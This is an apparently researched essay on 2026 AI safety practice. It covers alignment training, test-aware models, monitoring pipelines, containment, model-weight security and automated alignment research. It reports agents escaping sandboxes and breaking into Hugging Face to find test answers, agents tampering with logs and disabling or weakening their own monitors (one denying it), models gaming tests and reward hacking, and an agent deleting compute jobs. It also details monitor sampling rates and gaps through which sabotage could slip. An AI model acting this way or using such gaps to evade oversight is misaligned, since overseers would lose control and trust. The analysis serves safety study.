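Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with the tasks that teach restraint and another without them. In its tests, the version without them was slightly less aligned, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more useful, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake.

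Leaving out the tasks was a mistake in how the method was applied, and Anthropic has said it will not accept this kind of compromise in more powerful models. But the assessment also failed to show that the omission mattered. In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with a broader set of these tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the copy's average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released version.

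This is probably the best evidence in the 2026 record that alignment training can address a serious failure. Biased reasoning had also been declining in Anthropic's released models before the company began tracking it, from average scores of about 5 or 6 in the Claude 4 series to below 2 in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Staff had not trained directly against that score, so other improvements seem to have carried over to it. All these scores come from simulations, and evidence from real use would be stronger.

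Flawed training tasks are another known cause of misbehaviour. To measure their effect, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments that were open to reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of the July attack on Hugging Face, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, whereas none of the eight production models did.

A careful developer can reduce the number of poor tasks. During its freeze in April, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments it was using and reinstated them only after repairs. But it also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors.

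The problem with Mythos 5 also makes it less reassuring that the check of training data against Claude's constitution flagged nothing new. When Anthropic looked specifically for the origin of the biased reasoning, it found mild forms in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, but the rate did not rise during training and the company could not identify a single root cause.

The clean result therefore reflects a limit of the method, because a task with a broken scoring rule can look consistent with the constitution and still teach a model to make excuses. The check was so uninformative that dropping it from routine use was at most a small fault. Treating the clean result as strong evidence that the model was aligned would have been more serious.

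### Tests that models recognise

A model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about a set of rules against covert actions before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

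The models also became more likely to write that someone was testing them. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a summary of the study, reports that the rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. To see whether these remarks affected the models' behavior, the researchers edited their written reasoning. Removing remarks about being tested led to more covert actions, and adding them led to fewer, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*.

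Written remarks about being tested probably cannot explain most of o3's improvement. Even if each additional remark had prevented a covert action, that would account for only about 2 of the 12.6 percentage points. Either the training mostly worked, or o3 often recognised a test without writing that it had, and the published rates are not enough to tell which.

A case in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* shows why the reason for good behaviour matters. Researchers asked o3 to grade a record of itself underperforming on purpose, and told it that the developers would not release the model if they found out. It sometimes answered honestly only because it inferred that this was a test of its alignment. In rare cases it trusted the developers' claim that they could not read its reasoning, and gave a false answer.

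This awareness can also grow during training meant only to improve a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) examined an earlier stage of o3's training that had only this purpose. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. The study also tracked metagaming, its broader term for any reasoning about how someone might grade or supervise the model.

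Later alignment training did not reliably remove metagaming. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a test that tempts the model to falsify records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the second case, OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had adopted better reasons for behaving well or had merely stopped writing down its thoughts about grading.

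These results show a limit of behavioural testing more than a fault in how it is used. Training a model to score highly rewards it for working out how the scoring works. Penalising it for writing about tests could teach it only to stop mentioning them, and researchers would lose the evidence they now have.

An outside test in November 2026 found a sharper change in a newer model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often Anthropic's Claude Fable models took a forbidden shortcut in a task designed to tempt them. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days and the comparison uses a single task. Still, if Fable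 5.2 recognised a test without such a line, it could look much more honest in the test than it is in use.

OpenAI found an error in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether an agent respects warnings, and the comparison cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test.

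The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. Those that correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. Those that thought they should resist malicious instructions hidden in the task succeeded in 22.8%, perhaps because they mistook genuine warnings for part of an attack. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model only that it was in a test, its success rate did not change significantly. The rate rose sharply when they told it the right purpose and fell sharply when they told it a wrong one.

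This complicates the usual worry that models behave better when watched. A developer can overestimate or underestimate a model's safety, depending on what the model believes the testers want. Designers can fix part of the problem by making tests clearer, and OpenAI has begun tracking the gap to interpret its results better. The study covers only six models, and the match between tests and real cases is approximate.

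Tracking the gap also requires comparable cases from real use. OpenAI has many cases of coding agents encountering warnings, because this happens all the time. It has no similar record of models deciding whether to sabotage their successors, and it could only collect one by letting models face that decision. For the behaviour that matters most in automated research, developers would therefore have to rely on the test without knowing how much its results differed from what models do in real use.

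In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) described how each generation of the company's models is better at detecting tests than the last, according to Infobae. An environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Models can recognize even simulations built from real conversations when a simulated tool returns inconsistent answers. Developers therefore have to keep rebuilding their tests, and if AI makes models improve faster, the tests will go out of date faster too.

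Anthropic has acknowledged that it may underestimate evaluation awareness, and it now builds some scenarios from real internal records. It also plans to keep other arguments for safety so that it does not depend on behavioural tests alone, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

Interpretability could supply some of that other evidence, since it does not depend on what a model writes. To investigate the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal states into short descriptions. In 44 of the 234 steps where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tool indicated that the model also represented them as real. But such tools can invent details, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive on its own. Better research may overcome this limit. Until then, interpretability can give investigators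 a reason to look more closely, but it cannot replace behavioural tests.

### How long failures go unnoticed

The last assumption is that developers notice failures in time to undo them. The 2026 failures were recoverable, but Anthropic was slow to find them. Representative Greg Casar complained in a September letter to Amodei that the earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July had gone undetected for about three months. Casar (2026) added that Anthropic began reviewing its tests only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that nothing in the company's answers suggested it would have found the incidents on its own.

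The case from January took even longer to find. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 records missed it, and the company found it only in August, while preparing material for METR. By then it had moved on from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Opus 5. A wider search of about 481 million records, including training runs, then found no other cases of similar severity.

Anthropic was slow to discover the failure mainly because it had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, after the fact. It has since expanded its monitoring, which should help it notice failures sooner. But repairing a failure also requires understanding it. Anthropic needed several more weeks to establish that the models had reasoned in a biased way, and it still could not fully explain why Mythos 5 did so.

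OpenAI wrote in September that the industry had not solved these problems well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*.

Outsiders have begun to examine the tests as well as the models. METR agreed to an initial eight-week investigation of the Claude incidents, with access to records and staff. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (13 November), from the research organisation Transluce, describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and study how well the company's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. At the pace of progress that OpenAI classes as Critical, a new generation of models would arrive before a six-week project ended.

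## Monitoring, containment and security when AI agents do the research

Alignment training reduced some of the failures of 2026 but did not end them, and tests missed several of the worst. Developers therefore also rely on monitoring, containment and security. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), these measures are a second layer of defence and cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable. Research agents are harder to monitor, contain and secure than chatbots because they work for hours or days, run code they have written, and often have access to the computers on which the company trains its next model.

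### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models, one of them a research prototype it never meant to release, could exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had switched off the safeguards that block such work for customers, to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software packages from an internal service, and they found a way through it to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

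The test gave the agents a reason to cheat, because 198 of its 898 tasks were ones that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board came from that group.

Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour on these cybersecurity tests. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company considered these the riskiest because they combine capable models with tools, networks and sensitive systems. The cybersecurity tests also combined a capable model with tools, so by the same reasoning they warranted monitoring.

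Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, has an optional reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it examined. OpenAI also found that models attacked the surrounding infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they ran with Codex's normal instructions and tools. If those results hold, an unreleased model inside the company had weaker protection than a customer's coding assistant. This matters because automated research would take place almost entirely inside the company.

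Missing monitors contributed to the failure, but OpenAI also had warnings. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the package service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet, which an internal team noticed. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After the service crashed in early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company took it offline, closed the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day.

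Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some could have triggered an earlier response. The company connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Wider monitoring would have produced more alerts, but staff had already received one and let the test continue.

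### How OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring

Even before the attack, OpenAI had found that checking an agent's actions one at a time does not work when the agent runs for a long time. Each step can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to post its results only on Slack, while the public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox and then published its results on GitHub.

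OpenAI temporarily withdrew the model from internal use and built a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

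After the Hugging Face attack the company extended this approach to much more of its research. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes the system as it stood in late October, with cheap checks at the start and expensive ones later:

- Small classifiers called activation probes read the model's internal activity and flag anything that might be a problem. OpenAI accepts many false alarms at this stage, and also passes on a random 5% of what the probes do not flag.
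- An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and use of tools, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.
- An investigating agent reconstructs what happened from the longer record and can run code of its own in an isolated environment.
- For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the agent's record with outside evidence, such as network logs, and decides whether to alert a person.

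Frontier training runs and internal coding skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer, so the random sample matters mainly for other work, where it is meant to catch problems the probes miss. The sample is much better at catching repeated behaviour than single acts. If a model does something harmful once and the probes miss it, the act has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer, so a single well-chosen act of sabotage would probably get past the sample. If the model does it 14 times and the probes miss it each time, the chance that at least one case reaches the reviewer is about 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴). It takes 45 times to reach 90%.

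The rule for stopping work, which OpenAI announced in August, is probably the biggest improvement. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a critical alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. On 27 June the default was to continue, and the test went on because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Fortune (2026) also reports the new rule.

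The rule was still only partly implemented in October. The most urgent alerts usually arrived within 15 minutes, and some paused the work automatically. But OpenAI was still building a mechanism to stop the work whenever nobody had cleared a critical alert in time, according to Diario TI. Because there were too many false alarms to page staff around the clock for everything, only alerts from frontier training could page them at night. Alerts from other work paged staff during office hours, and alerts from internal coding paged no one, although coding agents do much of OpenAI's research.

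Monitoring can also be too slow. OpenAI wants to check frontier training and internal coding at least every 30 minutes. With another 30 minutes for the alert and 30 for the decision, an agent could continue for 90 minutes before anyone halted it. That would have been fast enough to halt the agents before the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened more than 30 hours after their first escape. But the model that published its results on GitHub took only an hour to find a way out. OpenAI writes that safeguards will have to operate at the speed of the agents.

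The evidence that the system works is encouraging but limited. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face case, its monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape. But OpenAI built those monitors after studying the same attack, and no one outside the company has published a check of the replay. The replay also did not test whether staff would have acted on the alert.

A case from September is better evidence because it was live. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later.

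METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks testing an older version of OpenAI's monitoring. They found that it may not have reviewed about 10% of the coding traffic it should have covered between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found. It has not published detection rates for the new version.

### Anthropic's missing classifiers and "eyes on everything"

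Anthropic had a much longer gap in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged conversations never reached anyone who might have noticed the problem. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers the classifiers are meant to stop.

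Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent in those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from people whose job was to test the models for dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the testers' transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

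That is probably right, since most of the conversations were short. But people read fewer than a hundred transcripts, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether Sonnet 5 flagged the right ones. The discovery also made Anthropic less sure of its other protections. The company wrote that it is now more likely to have similar problems it does not know about, and raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

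Anthropic's longer-term plan for addressing gaps like this is the "eyes on everything" goal in its Roadmap. AI would search central records of the company's critical development work. Anthropic hopes this will detect theft, sabotage and manipulation of a model's training, which could come from employees, outside attackers or the AI models themselves.

OpenAI uses its monitors mainly to catch an agent in time to stop it. Investigators could also use Anthropic's records to look up, months later, which people and agents had changed a model's training data. Searching old records can be very useful even when the first search misses something, as Anthropic's search of old test records for incidents like those in its cybersecurity tests shows.

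A smaller incident showed gaps in Anthropic's monitoring. Its February Risk Report lists several kinds of internal monitoring, including automatic review of coding sessions after the fact, checks on proposed code changes, and what employees happen to notice in their ordinary work. But some agents were running outside the monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, according to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), citing the August report. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because there is no record to check. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident. In August, its after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all activity on sensitive computing clusters.

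### Is wider coverage enough?

Both companies responded to gaps in their monitoring by expanding it, which was clearly necessary. But a company can only extend monitoring to places it has thought of. In its February report, Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so a list of monitored systems would have looked complete without them.

Agents also keep creating new work that monitors must cover. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that in October two of its agents went further and weakened the monitoring of their own work during routine coding jobs, and that one of them wrongly denied it. OpenAI did not consider these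 incidents its most severe. It could not yet tell whether the agents had interpreted their instructions too eagerly or tend to avoid being watched. It was making the monitors harder to disable.

One of those agents ran on Astra, which had done very well in tests of this kind of restraint. In one test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer's decision to reject an action, though it had the chance. In another, built from the hardest tasks in the cybersecurity test, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of attempts and Astra in none. Astra may well be better aligned than Sol, but the October case arose during ordinary programming, where the agent had no obvious conflict with a security rule to resolve.

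For monitors that read what an agent writes, coverage also helps only while the text is informative. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than earlier models', and Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that outside safety experts are concerned about this.

If a model gets a lower reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping, as OpenAI has observed. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training episode, and keeps the episode in training. This means training can keep rewarding the flagged behaviour until someone repairs the task. OpenAI accepts this drawback to avoid teaching models to hide misconduct in their reasoning. That seems the right choice while reading a model's reasoning remains one of the few ways to learn what the model is trying to do.

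### How much work people can check

Even if monitoring covered every agent and every agent recorded its reasoning honestly, somebody would still have to read the results. If agents do *a* days of work for each day of human work, and checking one day of agent work takes a fraction *f* of a human day, review takes up *a* × *f* of the staff's time.

OpenAI's ratio of agent work to staff time was 3.1 in mid-August. If a person can check a day of agent work in a tenth of a day, review takes 31% of staff time (3.1 × 0.1). At a ratio of 10, review would take all staff time.

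| Agent days per human day | Checking takes 2% of the time | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% of staff time | 10% | 30% |
| 3.1 | 6% | 31% | 93% |
| 10 | 20% | 100% | 300% |
| 30 | 60% | 300% | 900% |

Before June, according to OpenAI, its research agents' total running time was still below total human labour. The ratio of agent time to human labour therefore more than tripled in about two and a half months, although OpenAI restricted much of its research for part of that time. If the ratio tripled again, checking at 10% would take up nearly the whole working day.

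The 10% is an assumption, and the true figure must vary widely. A reviewer can see within minutes whether a program runs, but finding out whether an experiment was subtly rigged may take as long as repeating it. The 3.1 is also a rough measure of work, because it counts running time. An agent that spends six hours waiting for a training run leaves little to check, while one that writes code much faster than a person leaves more to check per hour than a person would. Researchers also do some of the checking already, since they often step in while the agents work.

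None of this changes the basic problem, because *f* would have to fall as fast as *a* rises. If a company's staff spend a fifth of their time on review, they can give each eight-hour day of agent work about 31 minutes at today's ratio. At a ratio of ten they have just under 10 minutes, and at a hundred they have about one minute, which is too little time for anyone to judge a day of research.

### AI reviewers

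Developers already use AI to do most of the monitoring of AI agents. Ellis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that an earlier OpenAI monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions in its first five months and passed about 1,000 to people, or at most one in ten thousand. Many of those 1,000 came from deliberate tests of the system. People at Anthropic also see only a tiny share of what its offline monitor flags.

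If AI reviewers pass only a share *e* of the work to humans, the human load becomes *a* × *f* × *e*. With *e* at 1%, a company could run a hundred agent days per human day and spend only 10% of its staff's time on checking. That is enough checking as long as the AI reviewers pass on the 1% that most needs it.

A low number of alerts cannot show that monitors catch misconduct, because a monitor that misses everything also produces few alerts. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts. If staff planted 300 violations in such a test and the monitor caught every one, they could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in a hundred violations of that kind. The result would apply much less to kinds of misconduct that nobody had thought to plant.

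A company could add a second reviewer, but it would help much only if it differed from the first. If each reviewer misses 1% of violations and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same violation once in 10,000 cases. Two copies of the same model with the same blind spots may still miss nearly one in a hundred. But developers have good reasons to use closely related models throughout. According to Diario TI, OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than monitors based on two other models, Terra and Luna, though partly because OpenAI had tuned the instructions for Sol. A developer will want its most capable model as the reviewer, and that is often its newest, with the shortest record of good behaviour.

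Using an older, well-understood model to supervise a newer one is a reasonable compromise today. It may stop working once a research agent can do things that the older model can't interpret. How long a trusted model can supervise newer ones would then depend on the capability gap between generations. Faster progress widens that gap, because new models improve more in the time it takes to test an old one.

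AI reviewers also need records that the agents under review cannot change. In the July attack, the agents sometimes tampered with their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from the software that graded them, but OpenAI found no attempt that altered the records its graders and monitors ultimately use. Full automation would make this protection harder to guarantee, because agents that do all the engineering also maintain the monitors, the logs and the tools for stopping a run. People would at least have to keep control of those systems, so the research would not be fully automated.

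### Containment

Containment has an advantage over monitoring as research speeds up, because blocking a connection works however fast the agents act and doesn't require anyone to understand the model's reasoning. The Hugging Face attack exposed containment's main weakness, which is indirect access. The agents had no internet access of their own but could reach a service that did.

OpenAI has since rebuilt its research environment on the assumption that any single part may fail. Code that a model writes runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. Two separate sets of network controls surround the virtual machine, and neither the agents' programs nor their supporting services are supposed to be able to change them. OpenAI also uses its own models to attack the environment and find security weaknesses. Astra and all cybersecurity work must meet the strictest standard.

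These controls take up research time, which affects how well they work. When OpenAI imposed stricter rules on Astra on 7 August, the computing power its reinforcement learning experiments used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Use of other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall, because researchers moved their work to models with fewer restrictions. That is harmless if the other models are less dangerous, but it means that containing only the most capable model lets most of the research continue under fewer restrictions.

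OpenAI expects models to drive most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. It argues that this will let protection improve as models become more capable, and attackers will certainly use AI as well. But containment has been the protection that depends least on trusting a model. If a model designs, tests and repairs the controls, a flaw in that model could affect both the research and its containment.

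### Stolen models and the RAND levels

Security also has to keep intruders out, and they have more reason to steal a model that can do AI research. A stolen chatbot will be out of date within a year or so, but a thief can use a stolen research model to develop better ones, running as many copies as their computers allow. A rival who was a year behind could catch up this way and then keep improving. The thief also gets the model without its classifiers and monitors, because these run alongside the model and are not part of its weights.

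The usual measure is the RAND Corporation's five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attackers that a company could withstand. SL1 is enough against amateurs, and SL2 is enough against professionals looking for an easy target. SL3 should stop criminal groups and insiders. SL4 should stop standard operations by the world's most capable state hackers, and SL5 should stop even their top-priority operations.

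Today's protections appear to fall short of SL4. In the February text of its Roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes and expects its models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but "most attackers" excludes the ones SL4 is about. OpenAI lists isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection and encryption of model weights among the stricter controls it introduced for its more capable models in August. These measures are sensible, but listing them doesn't show which attackers the whole system would stop.

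Anthropic recommends that the industry secure automated research against state-backed thieves and even a malicious chief executive, which is closer to SL5. It is working on security improvements, but these do not commit it to reaching SL4 or SL5.

Research agents make the model an insider, a problem that the RAND levels cover only in part. A company's defences against dishonest employees rely on those employees being few, working at human speed and fearing being caught. Dishonesty might not have been confined to a few of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents, because copies of one model share the same tendencies. If one would leak a secret in a given situation, most of them probably would.

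OpenAI has already had such an insider gain access to its internal systems. On 19 July, while the company was still unaware of its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters and obtained credentials for several other internal systems. They did not have to break into the company first, as an outside hacker would have, because OpenAI had already put them to work there.

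### Anthropic's two long-range security projects

Anthropic has two longer-term "moonshot" projects. One tests how the company could work under extreme security, and the other checks that answers come from the model that is supposed to have written them. Anthropic described the first results of both in October.

For the first project, Anthropic's engineers built a prototype of the company's main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security, and tested real kinds of work in it to see how much productivity they would lose. They examined the systems that would take longest to change if the company moved to an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection. They also listed the controls such a network needs and have begun adding them to the company's working systems.

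They prioritised other work over matching this with physical security. That is a fair choice for a first experiment on productivity, since physical security has little effect on how fast code runs. But the attackers at the top of RAND's scale can bribe an employee or get someone into a building, so the prototype cannot show that Anthropic could keep them out. The October update also gives no figure for the lost productivity. Other developers would find that number more useful than almost anything else from the project, because fear of a large loss is a main reason for not isolating research.

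In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to put some inference systems, the computers that run finished models, into isolated environments in the near future. These positions are compatible because a finished model needs little more than questions going in and answers coming out, while researchers constantly need new code, data and software packages. The service that OpenAI's agents abused existed to supply such packages. On a fully isolated network, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, though they could still have taken over other machines on that network.

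When Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, it had a prototype, an inventory and the first of the new controls. That put it well ahead of where it was in the spring, but it does not yet have an environment where its research would be safe from a state's best hackers.

The second project, inference verification, deals with tampering. A model's answer passes through many computers before it reaches the researcher or program that asked for it. Along the way, an intruder, a dishonest employee or an AI agent might change the text or swap in a different model. Anthropic's prototype runs on the systems that serve its models and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company has also begun to sign all the text that its models produce internally, by attaching a cryptographic mark that no longer matches if the text changes. This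 has already caught one extremely rare and harmless fault.

Anthropic first called the project "provable inference" but dropped the name because strict proof is only one of several ways to become confident that the text is genuine. The work is useful now against ordinary intruders, and it would become more useful with AI reviewers. If one model reports that another has done nothing wrong, staff need to know that the report came from the reviewer and that nobody edited it on the way. Signing can establish this, but not whether the reviewer was right or honest, since a misaligned model's report would also carry a valid signature.

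## Using AI systems to do the alignment research

Developers already use AI to review most of what their agents do, because there are too few people to read it all. For much the same reason, they expect to need AI for alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that they have far more promising research directions than researchers to work on them.

Automated alignment research is the use of AI systems to devise, run and judge alignment research. It would connect the two kinds of safety work, because a developer would produce the methods it needs for its next models by using models that are still safe enough to trust.

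### The plan for an automated alignment researcher

OpenAI's short-lived Superalignment team wanted to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem (AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, still favours this approach. According to Transformer, he considers building such an AI "much easier" than aligning one that is smarter than people.

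*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes the plan as a process that repeats with each new model. People and the current model together research how to align the next model, and estimate how likely it is to be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the risk looks low enough, the developer uses the new model to help do the same research on the one after it. People hand over more of the research with each generation.

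The chain's reliability depends on the accuracy of its estimates. If each estimate had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a chain of ten would be entirely right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

The first model in the chain must also already be trustworthy. Joe Carlsmith, who works on Claude's constitution at Anthropic, points out that an AI capable and empowered enough to help much with safety could also disempower humanity, so developers would need a good deal of alignment before they could safely automate alignment research. The researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public test that shows whether a model is aligned enough for this work, or of any agreement on what "enough" would mean.

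Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute list three ways the plan could fail. A scheming model could sabotage the research. The research could fail to find a solution, though the developer would at least know this. Or the research could look convincing but be wrong, even though no model was trying to deceive anyone. They focus on this last case because better monitoring for sabotage would not prevent it.

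### Why it matters whether a task has a score

An automated researcher repeatedly proposes a method, trains a model with it and measures the result, and then someone decides whether to trust that result. Agents can already propose methods and train models. How much of the measuring and judging they can do depends on the task.

Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if it has a clear measure of success, such as whether a program runs or a mathematical proof is valid, and fuzzy if it doesn't. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. People can reliably tell whether a photograph contains a bus, although they would struggle to write down a rule for it. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones where human judgement is often wrong in the same direction, such as deciding whether a set of test results shows that a model is safe.

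Capabilities research has fewer tasks that are hard to score, because developers can usually measure the ability they want to improve. Alignment researchers need to know whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but nobody can safely give it that chance. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then judge what the scores mean. If AI automates the tasks with clear scores first, it will probably speed up capabilities research more than alignment research.

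### Learning from a weaker supervisor

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues published an experiment on a problem that resembles people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A small, weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to do as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

The score is the share of the performance gap recovered. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, a score of 0.23 would mean 64.6% accuracy and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

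Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a task that involved predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97. They used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

The agents had several advantages in this comparison. They could invent new methods, while the people were tuning existing ones, and they had far more working hours. They could also submit answers to the scoring system as often as they liked, so the test data helped them choose their methods.

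They used this access in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some agents worked out the correct label for a test question by changing their answer to that question alone and checking whether the score rose. Others trained many copies of a model with different random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. On a programming task, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge, which gave them the answers without the weak teacher's help. When the researchers blocked these methods, the agents found others.

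The best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, which suggests that it was not specific to one dataset. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, which was the study's only test at the scale that matters to a developer. The method improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise, though the researchers suspect that they adapted it poorly.

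### Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures

Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), was broader and harder to cheat in. Claude agents trained models to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), reward hacking and power seeking. The models were small, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

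For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Before each attempt, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and a monitoring model compared the paper with the code. The monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour. If it approved the method, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result.

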